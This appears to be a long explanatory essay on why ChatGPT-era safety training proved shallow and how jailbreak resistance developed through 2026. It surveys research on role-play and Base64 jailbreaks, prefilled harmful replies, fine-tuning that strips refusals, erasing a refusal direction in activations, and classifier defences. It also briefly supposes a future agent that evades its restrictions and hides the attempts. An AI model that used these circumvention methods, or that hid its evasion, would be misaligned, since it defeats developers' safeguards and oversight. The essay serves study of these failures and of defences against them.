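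Christiano thought releasing the model anyway made sense for OpenAI. The information was easy to find with a search engine, so someone gained very little by getting the model to write it as a poem. The company was probably more worried about bad publicity and about nudging ordinary users in bad directions, and safeguards mostly addressed both concerns if people had to go out of their way to avoid them. A public failure also gave other researchers a result to improve on. He suspected OpenAI told itself that it was releasing models to learn from users, which he considered partly true but exaggerated to justify moving faster.

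Christiano still thought AI companies were on track to run a large risk of catastrophe, and he worried that they would ignore warnings about this if the people giving them were wrong about what the companies knew. He wrote that the real limit was that OpenAI "doesn't have a working strategy". He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what OpenAI had foreseen, but neither thought it had a reliable fix.

### "Could not" or "did not need to"

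The speed of the first jailbreaks doesn't show whether OpenAI couldn't prevent them or chose not to try, because someone would almost certainly have succeeded on the first day in either case. It is more useful to know what the company expected, how hard it tried to prevent them, and what happened when it tried harder.

Yudkowsky suggested that OpenAI could have proved it expected the jailbreaks by publishing hashes of its four best attacks before the release. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. Once users had found the same attacks, OpenAI could have published the original texts.

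Without such a record, most of the evidence is what staff said afterwards. Leike told Heaven that "it's not like we didn't know that jailbreaking was possible before the release", and Agarwal said the team had not completely missed the jailbreaks. They said this about three months later, and Yudkowsky had predicted that OpenAI's staff would convince themselves they had expected the result. The warning in the launch announcement is better evidence because it came first, though it did not mention how easy the attacks would be.

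Yudkowsky's evidence was that ChatGPT kept denying abilities it had. He inferred that its trainers had believed the denials were mostly true. Christiano thought there was almost no chance of this, and guessed that the model had generalised from a few demonstrations, such as a reply that it could not browse the internet. Another commenter, Quintin Pope, found that about 80% of the time ChatGPT denied being able to generate random numbers, and doubted that OpenAI had trained it to do so. Yudkowsky accepted that OpenAI probably hadn't trained these replies in detail. Christiano seems to have been right on the narrow question of whether the company knew its model could be broken.

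It is less clear whether OpenAI's staff knew how badly ChatGPT could be broken. One commenter noted that Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers had not broken its best RLHF model nearly as badly as internet users broke ChatGPT. Christiano replied that Anthropic's own researchers had found role-play attacks informally, so building a model that resisted attacks was harder than discovering that one existed. He agreed that a public release was a better way to learn how bad the worst attacks were.

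OpenAI's preparation for the ChatGPT launch was modest compared with what it could have done. According to Heaven, the team prepared as it had for earlier models because it considered that standard sufficient. Christina Kim, who worked on ChatGPT, recalled a two-week sprint focused heavily on red teaming, when the system's vulnerabilities were still untested. Willison (2023) quotes a report that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. Christiano guessed that OpenAI had done less research on the problem than outsiders thought, because GPT-3's main commercial weakness was that it wasn't smart enough.

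Jacob Hilton, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, noted that WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system, had used about 20,000 human comparisons, whereas GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. He expected that making models resistant enough to jailbreaks for practical purposes would be difficult, but easier than stopping them from making things up. If it succeeded, he hoped nobody would conclude that aligning much smarter models would be as easy.

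In the months after OpenAI had a valuable product to protect, it trained against published jailbreaks and users found new ones, so low stakes were probably not the whole explanation. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reported in April that OpenAI still encouraged people to push its models' limits and learned from what they found. Both sides were partly right, since OpenAI's methods apparently could make jailbreaks harder but not stop them, and its incentives did not require stopping them before it released a chatbot.

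### Whether a jailbreak counts as misalignment

When someone jailbroke ChatGPT, the model did what its user asked. One commenter compared the model to a genie that follows every order and lets each new one override the last. Nora Belrose and Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that jailbreaks were not evidence that AI was hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way for the user, rather than the developer, to control it.

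Whether a successful jailbreak shows misalignment depends on whose wishes count. A model that writes an offensive poem on request has done what its user wanted. InstructGPT's developers had deliberately allowed this, so they would hardly have considered it a failure, but ChatGPT's developers had trained it to refuse. The jailbreaks are therefore evidence of misalignment with the developer, but not with the user.

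Even from the developer's point of view, the fault may lie in robustness rather than in what the model is trying to do. A commenter described a user who claimed to own a chemical factory and asked which chemicals to guard against thieves making drugs. If the story were true, a careful assistant might well help, and ChatGPT had no way to check. A pharmacist who accepts a good forgery of a prescription has made a mistake, but we wouldn't usually say that the pharmacist doesn't care about patients. (Redwood's researchers had drawn a similar line between failures of understanding and failures of intent.)

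The opposing view is that a disposition was never a value if it disappears when someone rewords a request. Alexander came close to this view when he described ChatGPT as an alien that training had beaten into a vaguely human shape. He cited users who had got forbidden answers by writing in a cutesy internet dialect, putting a line of code before the request, or using Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

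These cases are harder to excuse than the factory owner's story, because they gave the model no reason to comply, not even a false one. If a pharmacist refused dangerous requests in English but granted them in code, we would conclude that the refusals had little to do with protecting patients. Fictional jailbreaks fall in between, because a story can justify describing a crime but not including instructions that would work outside the story.

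Alexander also argued that ChatGPT's failures were not due to ignorance. When users asked it to play Yudkowsky, it explained in his voice why what it was doing was wrong and then did it anyway. This is good evidence that the model could produce the moral argument, but weaker evidence about its motives, since writing the argument may have been part of the role.

ChatGPT seems to have learned something fairly general about bigotry, though it failed on unfamiliar kinds of request. "Never a value" therefore goes too far as a description of everything it had learned. In December 2022 Benjamin Wittes of Lawfare tried to get antisemitic poems out of it. ChatGPT kept refusing and replied that people should be evaluated as individuals. The most he could get was a poem about a banker with a big nose, which barely used either detail. A list of banned words would not have produced that behaviour. People's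 values also fail under pressure, as another commenter pointed out, but few people face thousands of strangers who can restart the conversation after every refusal.

In 2022 a user always had to start the jailbreak, and ChatGPT showed no sign of trying to escape its restrictions. A critic of the optimistic view argued that this could change with more capable systems. If a model became an agent with a lasting goal, its restrictions would get in the way, and it might try to get around them. If developers corrected every attempt they noticed, they might end up favouring agents that hid their attempts. The ChatGPT jailbreaks are not direct evidence that this would happen, but they show that the restrictions had gaps such an agent could use.

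### The model as a player of characters

Another reading was that a language model does not have one set of values to be aligned or misaligned. A pseudonymous writer called janus had published this view in *Simulators* in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Janus argued that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator that can produce many characters, called simulacra. The simulator relates to its characters as the laws of physics relate to the objects that obey them. A character may have goals, but it doesn't follow that the simulator shares them, and the character can disappear when the text changes.

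On this account, RLHF makes one character, the polite assistant, much more likely to appear and harder to dislodge, rather than giving the model values. The refusals belong to that character, and a jailbreak works by making the text fit a different one. This explains why role-play was so effective, and why falsely claiming that a special mode existed could work.

In *The Waluigi Effect*, published in March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games.) Nardo's reasons were that texts often state a rule just before someone breaks it, that stories often pair a hero with an opposite, and that once a text has described a character in detail, specifying the reverse takes little extra information.

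Nardo also claimed that a conversation could turn from good to bad more easily than back again. A villain can pretend to be good, but a sincerely good character would not act like a villain. Suppose the model treats the assistant as a pretender with probability $w$, and a pretender misbehaves in each reply with probability $\varepsilon$, while a sincere assistant never does. After one good reply, the probability becomes

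$$w' = \frac{w(1-\varepsilon)}{w(1-\varepsilon) + (1-w)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero for now because the pretender is waiting to misbehave, then $w' = w$, and good behaviour gives no evidence either way. A single bad reply raises $w$ to 1, and no amount of later good behaviour can lower it.

The argument also has weak points under the same model. If $w$ starts at 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, fifty good replies in a row reduce $w$ to about 4%, so a long record of good behaviour is some evidence against a pretender. Because only pretenders misbehave, at most 10% of conversations can turn bad unless a user adds text that suits a villain. The asymmetry is real under these assumptions, but not every conversation drifts towards the villain.

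The assumption that a model cannot recover once it starts misbehaving also looks too strong. Ganguli and colleagues had recorded a conversation in which an RLHF model went along with a harmful request for some time and then refused. Nardo's evidence included conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile in early 2023 and did not become friendly again. People shared those conversations because they had gone badly, so they are weak evidence of how often others recovered.

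The broader simulator account has problems too. It fits a base model best, because RLHF rewards replies that people like, whether or not they are probable continuations of a text. It is also easy to apply after the fact, since any refusal can be attributed to the assistant and any failure to some other character. It does suggest that a rewording should work better if it evokes a different character, but the Base64 jailbreaks don't fit that well, because encoding a question doesn't evoke a villain. Yudkowsky added another objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it, so the system producing the characters may be more capable than any of them, and knowing the characters would not tell us what it can do.

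### What was left of the case for optimism

On 5 December, five days after ChatGPT's release, Leike published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which gave five reasons to think OpenAI's plan could work. The jailbreaks affect these reasons differently.

| Leike's reason | Effect of the jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| AI development had turned out more favourable to alignment than expected | Mixed: the models knew a lot about human values but did not act on them reliably |
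| The goal was only to align a system that could help with further alignment research | Little direct effect, since researchers using it would not be trying to jailbreak it |
| Judging work is easier than producing it | Little effect: people easily recognised most bad replies once they saw them |
| Developers could improve their methods step by step | Some support, as long as mistakes were cheap |
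| Language models would become smart enough to do useful alignment research | None |

Leike and Alexander came closest to agreeing about the step-by-step approach. ChatGPT's users found failures, which OpenAI used as training data. But this only works if the developer notices and survives each failure. Leike wrote that aligning systems smarter than people would look very different, and that developers always had to show that a new system was aligned enough. OpenAI had used a lower standard for ChatGPT. Schulman told Heaven that the team thought it "should be good to go" if it was more factual and safer than the models already available.

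In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Christiano still stood behind his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge its actions by their expected consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely. People might be unable to judge the consequences, and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He did not think improving RLHF automatically counted as progress on alignment.

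Jailbreaks were neither of those problems, because anyone could see what was wrong with most of the replies and the model wasn't waiting for an opportunity. In his comments on the release, Christiano expected developers to work out how to keep a model off forbidden subjects. He thought it might even be best if simple solutions failed, because researchers would then have to develop methods that might also work against a deliberately treacherous model.

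The failures weakened the premise that models would reliably follow safety instructions, at least when someone was trying to prevent it. They did not weaken the premise that models understood what people want, and in some ways they strengthened it. ChatGPT had to understand a good deal about what people want in order to write an example of how an AI should not respond, or to explain in character why its own answer was wrong. An optimist could still say that developers no longer had to teach a machine what harm was. They did have to make it act on that knowledge, and in 2022 nobody had shown how to do so reliably.

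Leike was still optimistic when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, in 2023, and language models were one of his main reasons. That year, he and Sutskever acknowledged that OpenAI's existing methods would not scale to superintelligence because they relied on people's ability to supervise the AI. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes that admission to support its own pessimism. Later assessments also distinguished between current models and more capable ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, described most current models as "pretty well aligned". In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike said that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman.

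## 2023 to 2026: why safety training was shallow

In December 2022 Yudkowsky could only guess that safety training narrowly blocks abilities the model still has. Researchers have since tested versions of that idea. Meta, Google and other companies helped by releasing the weights of both base models and their safety-trained versions. Safety training could be "shallow" in several separate ways. It might affect only some kinds of request, change only the first words of a reply, depend on a small part of the model's internal activity, or be easy to undo. Any of these could be true without the others, and none would establish what a model values.

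### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues argued that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots, one of which they called competing objectives. A chatbot learns to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The role-play jailbreaks of ChatGPT fit this description. Training rewards the model for following harmless-looking instructions such as staying in character, and a sudden refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the story. Wei and colleagues blamed the training objective, including RLHF's penalty for drifting from the model it started with, so they did not expect the conflict to go away in larger models.

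The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it was never taught to refuse. The clearest case is the Base64 jailbreaks of December 2022, which one would expect if the safety training contained no encoded requests.

To test these ideas, the researchers tried 28 attacks on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' own red teaming. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. The most effective attack succeeded on 94% of them with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude, and every request got through to both models by at least one route. On 317 new requests, at least one of the top three attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. (Any answer on the forbidden topic counted as a success, whether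 or not it was accurate.)

When the researchers changed one attack so that it no longer made a refusal an unlikely continuation, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Claude resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format, and other attacks still worked on it. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand Base64. GPT-4 had gained that ability, but its safety training didn't cover it, and the model complied with about a third of the harmful requests in one Base64 test.

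Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their evidence for why safety training failed was indirect, because they couldn't inspect either company's training data.

### How far into a reply the training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured shallowness in a different sense. They took a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, cut the answer off just before token $k$, and compared what a safety-trained model and its base model would write next:

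$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Askell and colleagues used for context distillation. If $D_k$ is close to zero, safety training has hardly changed what the model does at that point. Qi and colleagues calculated $D_k$ for 330 harmful requests on versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. $D_k$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest.

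A made-up example shows what this pattern means. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. The base model refuses 5% of the time and the safety-trained model 98%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence at the first token is

$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.05} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.95} \approx 2.84$$

Now suppose the reply has opened by complying. At each later point where it could turn back, the base model does so 2% of the time and the safety-trained model 4%. The divergence there is only

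$$0.04 \ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} + 0.96 \ln\frac{0.96}{0.98} \approx 0.008$$

With ten such points, the safety-trained model completes a harmful reply about 1.3% of the time ($0.02 \times 0.96^{10}$), compared with 78% for the base model. Any test using plain requests would show a huge improvement. But if something gets the safety-trained model past its opening, it completes the harmful reply 66% of the time, not very far below the base model's 82%.

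Real models behaved similarly. The safety-trained Llama-2 answered almost none of the 330 requests when asked normally. But it produced harmful text 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40.

Without safety training, the base Llama-2 and Gemma models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests, respectively. Starting their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. Neither model had been trained to refuse, but both had learned from ordinary text that a person who starts by declining usually continues to decline. A developer could therefore get an excellent score on this test by teaching a model only to begin its replies with a refusal. The safety-trained Llama-2 did begin 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

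There are several likely reasons why safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues pointed out that people who write example refusals naturally put the refusal first, rather than stopping halfway through a dangerous recipe. In RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises what it would write there. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, added that the penalty for drifting from the earlier model favours the smallest change that earns the reward. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the argument mathematically. When the start of a reply largely determines the rest, adjusting the weights has little effect on the later probabilities, so the training signal concentrates on the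 first tokens.

This helps to explain why asking ChatGPT for a new reply sometimes got past a refusal in 2022. The main obstacle may have been the model's choice of opening words, which was partly random. The result may also apply beyond safety. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes earlier comparisons in which base models and chatbots differed almost entirely in politeness, linking phrases and safety disclaimers, while the content words stayed the same.

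### Training a model to change course

If shallow training caused these weaknesses, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example reply was an ordinary refusal. The rest of the time, it started with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then broke off to refuse. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also trained it to repeat its earlier answers to harmless requests.

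| Attack on Llama-2 | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding computer-optimised text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Trying many settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The fine-tuning raised $D_k$ at later tokens and reduced general usefulness only slightly. The model's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The last two rows are the most informative, because the new examples didn't contain those attacks. The improvement on them suggests that shallowness was part of the cause. But attacks using optimised text still succeeded about half as often as before, so shallowness was not the only cause.

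These tests also used harmful openings no longer than the 100 tokens that the training had covered. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested much longer ones. After 500 tokens, a Gemma 2 model with this kind of deeper training refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, though the ordinary safety-trained version hardly ever refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues argued that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. In a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reported that its improved training still failed 44.5% of the time, compared with about 70% for the other methods tested.

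People who run a model on their own computer can write the first 500 tokens of its reply, as can customers of any service that allows it. Where users can't do this, as in an ordinary chatbot, these tests are mainly useful for finding out what the training changed.

### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Businesses often fine-tune chatbots for their own purposes. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless and nobody intends that effect.

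Qi and colleagues later found that fine-tuning could weaken safety training, sometimes even when the training data was harmless. Brief training on a small set of harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered from 1.5% to 88.9%. Harmless data raised it less, to 23.4% for summarising conversations, 15.4% for database queries and 3.3% for school mathematics. Harmful examples corrupted Gemma just as easily, but none of the harmless datasets raised its share above 3%.

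Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed safety behaviour quickly, and it changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. The speed and location of the change are more telling than the removal itself, which isn't very surprising, since training had produced the behaviour. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens and a weak one for the rest. Llama-2 then answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. When fine-tuned to summarise conversations, the model did almost as well with the penalty as without it.

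The penalty could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service, because the company controls the training. It doesn't constrain people who have downloaded the weights, since they can train without it.

### A simple direction inside the model

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer. One can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in that space. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtracted:

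$$r = \mu_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}$$

They did this at many layers and token positions, and kept the direction $r$ that had the strongest effect on refusals. Erasing that direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One model, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. This worked on all 13 open chatbots they tried, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They could also make the erasure permanent by editing the weights, which required no examples of harmful answers and left the models' other abilities largely intact.

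This finding concerns how narrow the safety mechanism is, whereas the shallowness Qi and colleagues measured concerns how early in the reply it acts. Of all the findings, this one comes closest to Yudkowsky's guess about a patch, because removing one small component stopped the model from refusing but left it capable.

However, the edit was less effective when Llama-2's default prompt, which contained safety guidelines, was in place. The edited 7-billion-parameter version complied with 22.6% of harmful test requests with that prompt, compared with 79.9% without it. Also, disabling a system by removing one part doesn't show that the system is simple.

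*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, unclear and impossible requests, and found that each had its own direction. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, and the choice of direction mostly changed how it phrased the refusal. With the safety direction erased, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the unclear and impossible requests. A single direction can therefore control refusals well, but it doesn't fully explain how a model produces them.

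### Whether a prompt can always bring out what remains

All these experiments concern particular models. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) tried to prove more generally that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without eliminating it, some prompt will bring it out. Their theorem depends on three assumptions.

- The model is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one, $P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$, where the weight $\alpha$ of the bad component may be tiny but isn't zero.
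- The components stay distinguishable. However much text the bad component has written, its next sentence differs from what the good component would write by an expected divergence of more than $\beta$.
- The bad component is bad after any prompt. On a scale from $-1$ (worst) to $+1$ (best), its average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$.

Under these assumptions, for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The prompt needs to be no longer than

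$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. The reasoning resembles Nardo's argument about characters. Each sentence that is typical of the bad component is evidence that this component is writing, and it multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$. After $n$ sentences the odds are roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

If $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $\beta$ is 5, the odds are about even after four sentences and 72 to 1 after five. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer, reaching the same odds would take fewer than two more sentences.

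The same approach applies to some defences. A developer's safety prompt increases the length of the attack needed, in proportion to the prompt's own length. Choosing the best of $n$ replies, as Anthropic did with $n=16$ in 2022, adds at most $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the attack, or about half a sentence in this example.

Real models probably don't fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires that a little bad behaviour predicts more of it. Human writing has this property to some extent, and so did the conversations in which Gopher became steadily ruder. The theorem doesn't show that a prompt can trigger any behaviour with a non-zero probability, although people sometimes summarise it that way. If a model wrote an insult with a probability of one in a billion at every sentence, whatever came before, no prompt could make the insult more likely, because there would be no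 bad component for a prompt to select.

The third assumption has the same weakness as Nardo's argument, because models can recover after misbehaving, and the training by Qi and colleagues encouraged them to. If a bad passage no longer predicts a bad continuation, the bound does not apply in this form.

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot to show a bad trait and fed its sentences to the original. The original started behaving like the copy after a few sentences, roughly the length their formula predicted. This supports the mechanism, but the traits they tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, were much milder than helping with a weapon. They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger for the chatbot than for its base model, and conjectured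 that RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to select.

Even where the theorem holds, it has limited practical relevance. It proves that a prompt exists but doesn't show how a user with no access to the bad component would find it. It covers only the next sentence, not a long and accurate set of instructions, and it doesn't account for safeguard classifiers.

### Moving the decision out of the opening words

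By 2026 some researchers had stopped trying to make every part of a reply equally safe. Ma, Liu and colleagues accepted in *SHALLOWDEFEND* (October 2026) that a short passage at the start tends to determine the rest, and tried to make better use of that passage. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the right decision at the end of a conversation. They designed the method for attacks spread over several messages, because models had become much better at refusing harmful requests made in a single message.

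The version that needed no outside judge raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average rate of safe replies on five tests from 59.9% to 90.4%. On attacks written by people, the rate rose only from 38.0% to 58.5%. The model also refused more harmless requests, with refusals on one test rising from 10.0% to 20.4%.

Ma and colleagues then compared the model before and after this training, token by token. The two versions differed throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision, and the difference faded during the reply. So the training affected more than the first few words, but most of its effect still came before the answer began. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed too, so the decision would be an obvious target for anyone able to tamper with it. The attacks in the tests followed fixed scripts and couldn't adapt to the new defence.

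*SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) reports a more lasting change. After a model was trained to reason about safety, its divergence from the original model stayed high throughout its responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. A large divergence means that training changed the text, but it doesn't guarantee that the changes would withstand an attack.

### Whether reasoning models are less shallow

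Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In principle, this gives them a chance to detect a harmful request even if it didn't look harmful at first. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* on four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters and found much less deliberation than the chains of thought suggested.

A simple classifier, trained on the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning, predicted whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly between 84% and 95% of the time. The token itself was almost useless for prediction, so the information was in the model's internal state.

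That alone isn't a fault, as the researchers noted, because many requests are easy to judge. They therefore also checked whether the reasoning could change the outcome. They kept the first 20% of a chain of thought, generated eight endings from that point, and computed

$$4q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of endings that refused. The result is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the endings agree. The average was below 0.2, about what one would see if 95% of the endings agreed. Passages where the model seemed to change its mind usually had little effect, and about 74% of them came after the outcome was practically fixed.

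Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests. None of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more compliant overall, and one became more cautious.

*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that longer reasoning made safety less robust. For one Qwen model, its measure of alignment failure rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% at a reasoning length of 4,096. For a larger Qwen model, it rose from 3.1% to 5.4%.

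Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied small models that had learned to reason about safety rules by imitating stronger ones. The old behaviour remained after this training and competed with the new. The models still gave some unsafe replies, and in those cases their internal state was closer to that of the model before safety training. For many of the requests they failed on, more than half of eight attempts were safe. Choosing the attempt least like the original model cut the success rate of attacks by roughly 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

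Training a model to reason about safety can therefore change more of its output, but a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model is weighing anything up. Nearly all of this work used open models much smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026, which may behave differently.

### Shallow refusals and shallow values

Nearly all of the experiments measured whether a model refused or gave a harmful answer, so they are much stronger evidence that a model's refusals are superficial than that its values are.

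Zhang and colleagues found that models' activations still indicate whether a reply is harmful long after the models have stopped refusing. They interrupted harmful replies with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and trained a simple classifier on the activations there. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy, and it still worked 2,500 tokens into a reply, where ordinary refusals had almost disappeared. When models continued from the marker, they often refused. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The tendency to refuse remained, but it mostly took effect at the point where replies begin.

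Other researchers have distinguished a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, and that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness direction in place. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions are nearly unrelated in some layers, and suggests that certain jailbreaks exploit this separation.

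However, a model can recognise harm without being disposed to avoid it. Some of this recognition probably comes from pretraining, because a program that predicts text has to distinguish a threat from a joke in order to continue either of them. A classifier can also find information in a network whether or not the network uses it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the classifier could detect harm almost perfectly from the activations of a DeepSeek model that seldom refused.

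The results can be read pessimistically or optimistically. A model that registers harm and continues anyway doesn't seem to be acting on any concern about harm. But if it stops as soon as it gets a natural opportunity to start again, it has some disposition to avoid harm, and the training may have connected that disposition to too few situations. It is hard to choose between these readings because the researchers wrote part of the model's response themselves, using words it would rarely have produced on its own.

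A better test of values would look at behaviour other than refusal. For example, one could give a model an innocent task with a hidden danger to a third person, see whether it mentions the danger, then erase the refusal direction and repeat the test. If the warnings disappeared along with the refusals, that would be evidence that the model's concern for others was as narrow as its tendency to refuse. If the warnings continued, the training would have taught the model something that the refusal experiments can't detect.

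## 2023 to 2026: how far resistance to jailbreaks improved

After 2023, the leading developers tried to make their models' narrow refusals more robust and added safeguards around the models. By 2026, experts needed hours or days, rather than minutes, to find a reliable jailbreak for the best-defended systems on the most dangerous subjects. Resistance improved much less for other systems and subjects, and Anthropic, whose safeguards were among the strongest, still expected people to find jailbreaks.

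### Several imperfect layers

When ChatGPT launched, its main protection was refusal training. In 2023, researchers showed that automated attacks developed on one model often worked on others, which made the weakness of relying on refusal training clearer. Developers kept training against known attacks, but they increasingly treated refusals as one layer of protection among several. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists other layers, including live monitoring of conversations, bans for malicious users, and payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks.

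A second layer of defense helps more when it fails on different attacks from the first. Suppose refusal training fails against 10% of attacks, and a safeguard classifier also misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same attacks defeat both layers, 10% do.

### Training a classifier from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. They used language models to generate most of the training examples, whereas Redwood's contractors had written many of Redwood's by hand in 2022.

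1. The researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model with no refusal training writes requests on all these subjects, along with harmless and harmful answers.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and applies known kinds of jailbreak to them. A language model also writes new attacks.
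4. The researchers fine-tune the classifiers on the results, adding harmless text collected from contractors to reduce false alarms.

If a new danger appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users see each reply as it appears. It therefore estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. For a reply of $T$ tokens, the training minimises

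$$\lambda L_{\text{text}} - \sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_k + (1-y)\log(1-p_k)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_k$ is the estimate after $k$ tokens. $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, with weight $\lambda$. Because the sum covers every position, the classifier learns to predict early on where a reply is heading. Sharma and colleagues got better results when they set $p_k$ to the highest estimate so far, which matches how the system works, since it can't take back a decision to stop.

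A classifier of this kind makes up for one weakness of refusal training, which is that it mostly affects how a reply begins. Getting the model to open with a few compliant words does little for an attacker if the classifier is still checking the reply hundreds of tokens later.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

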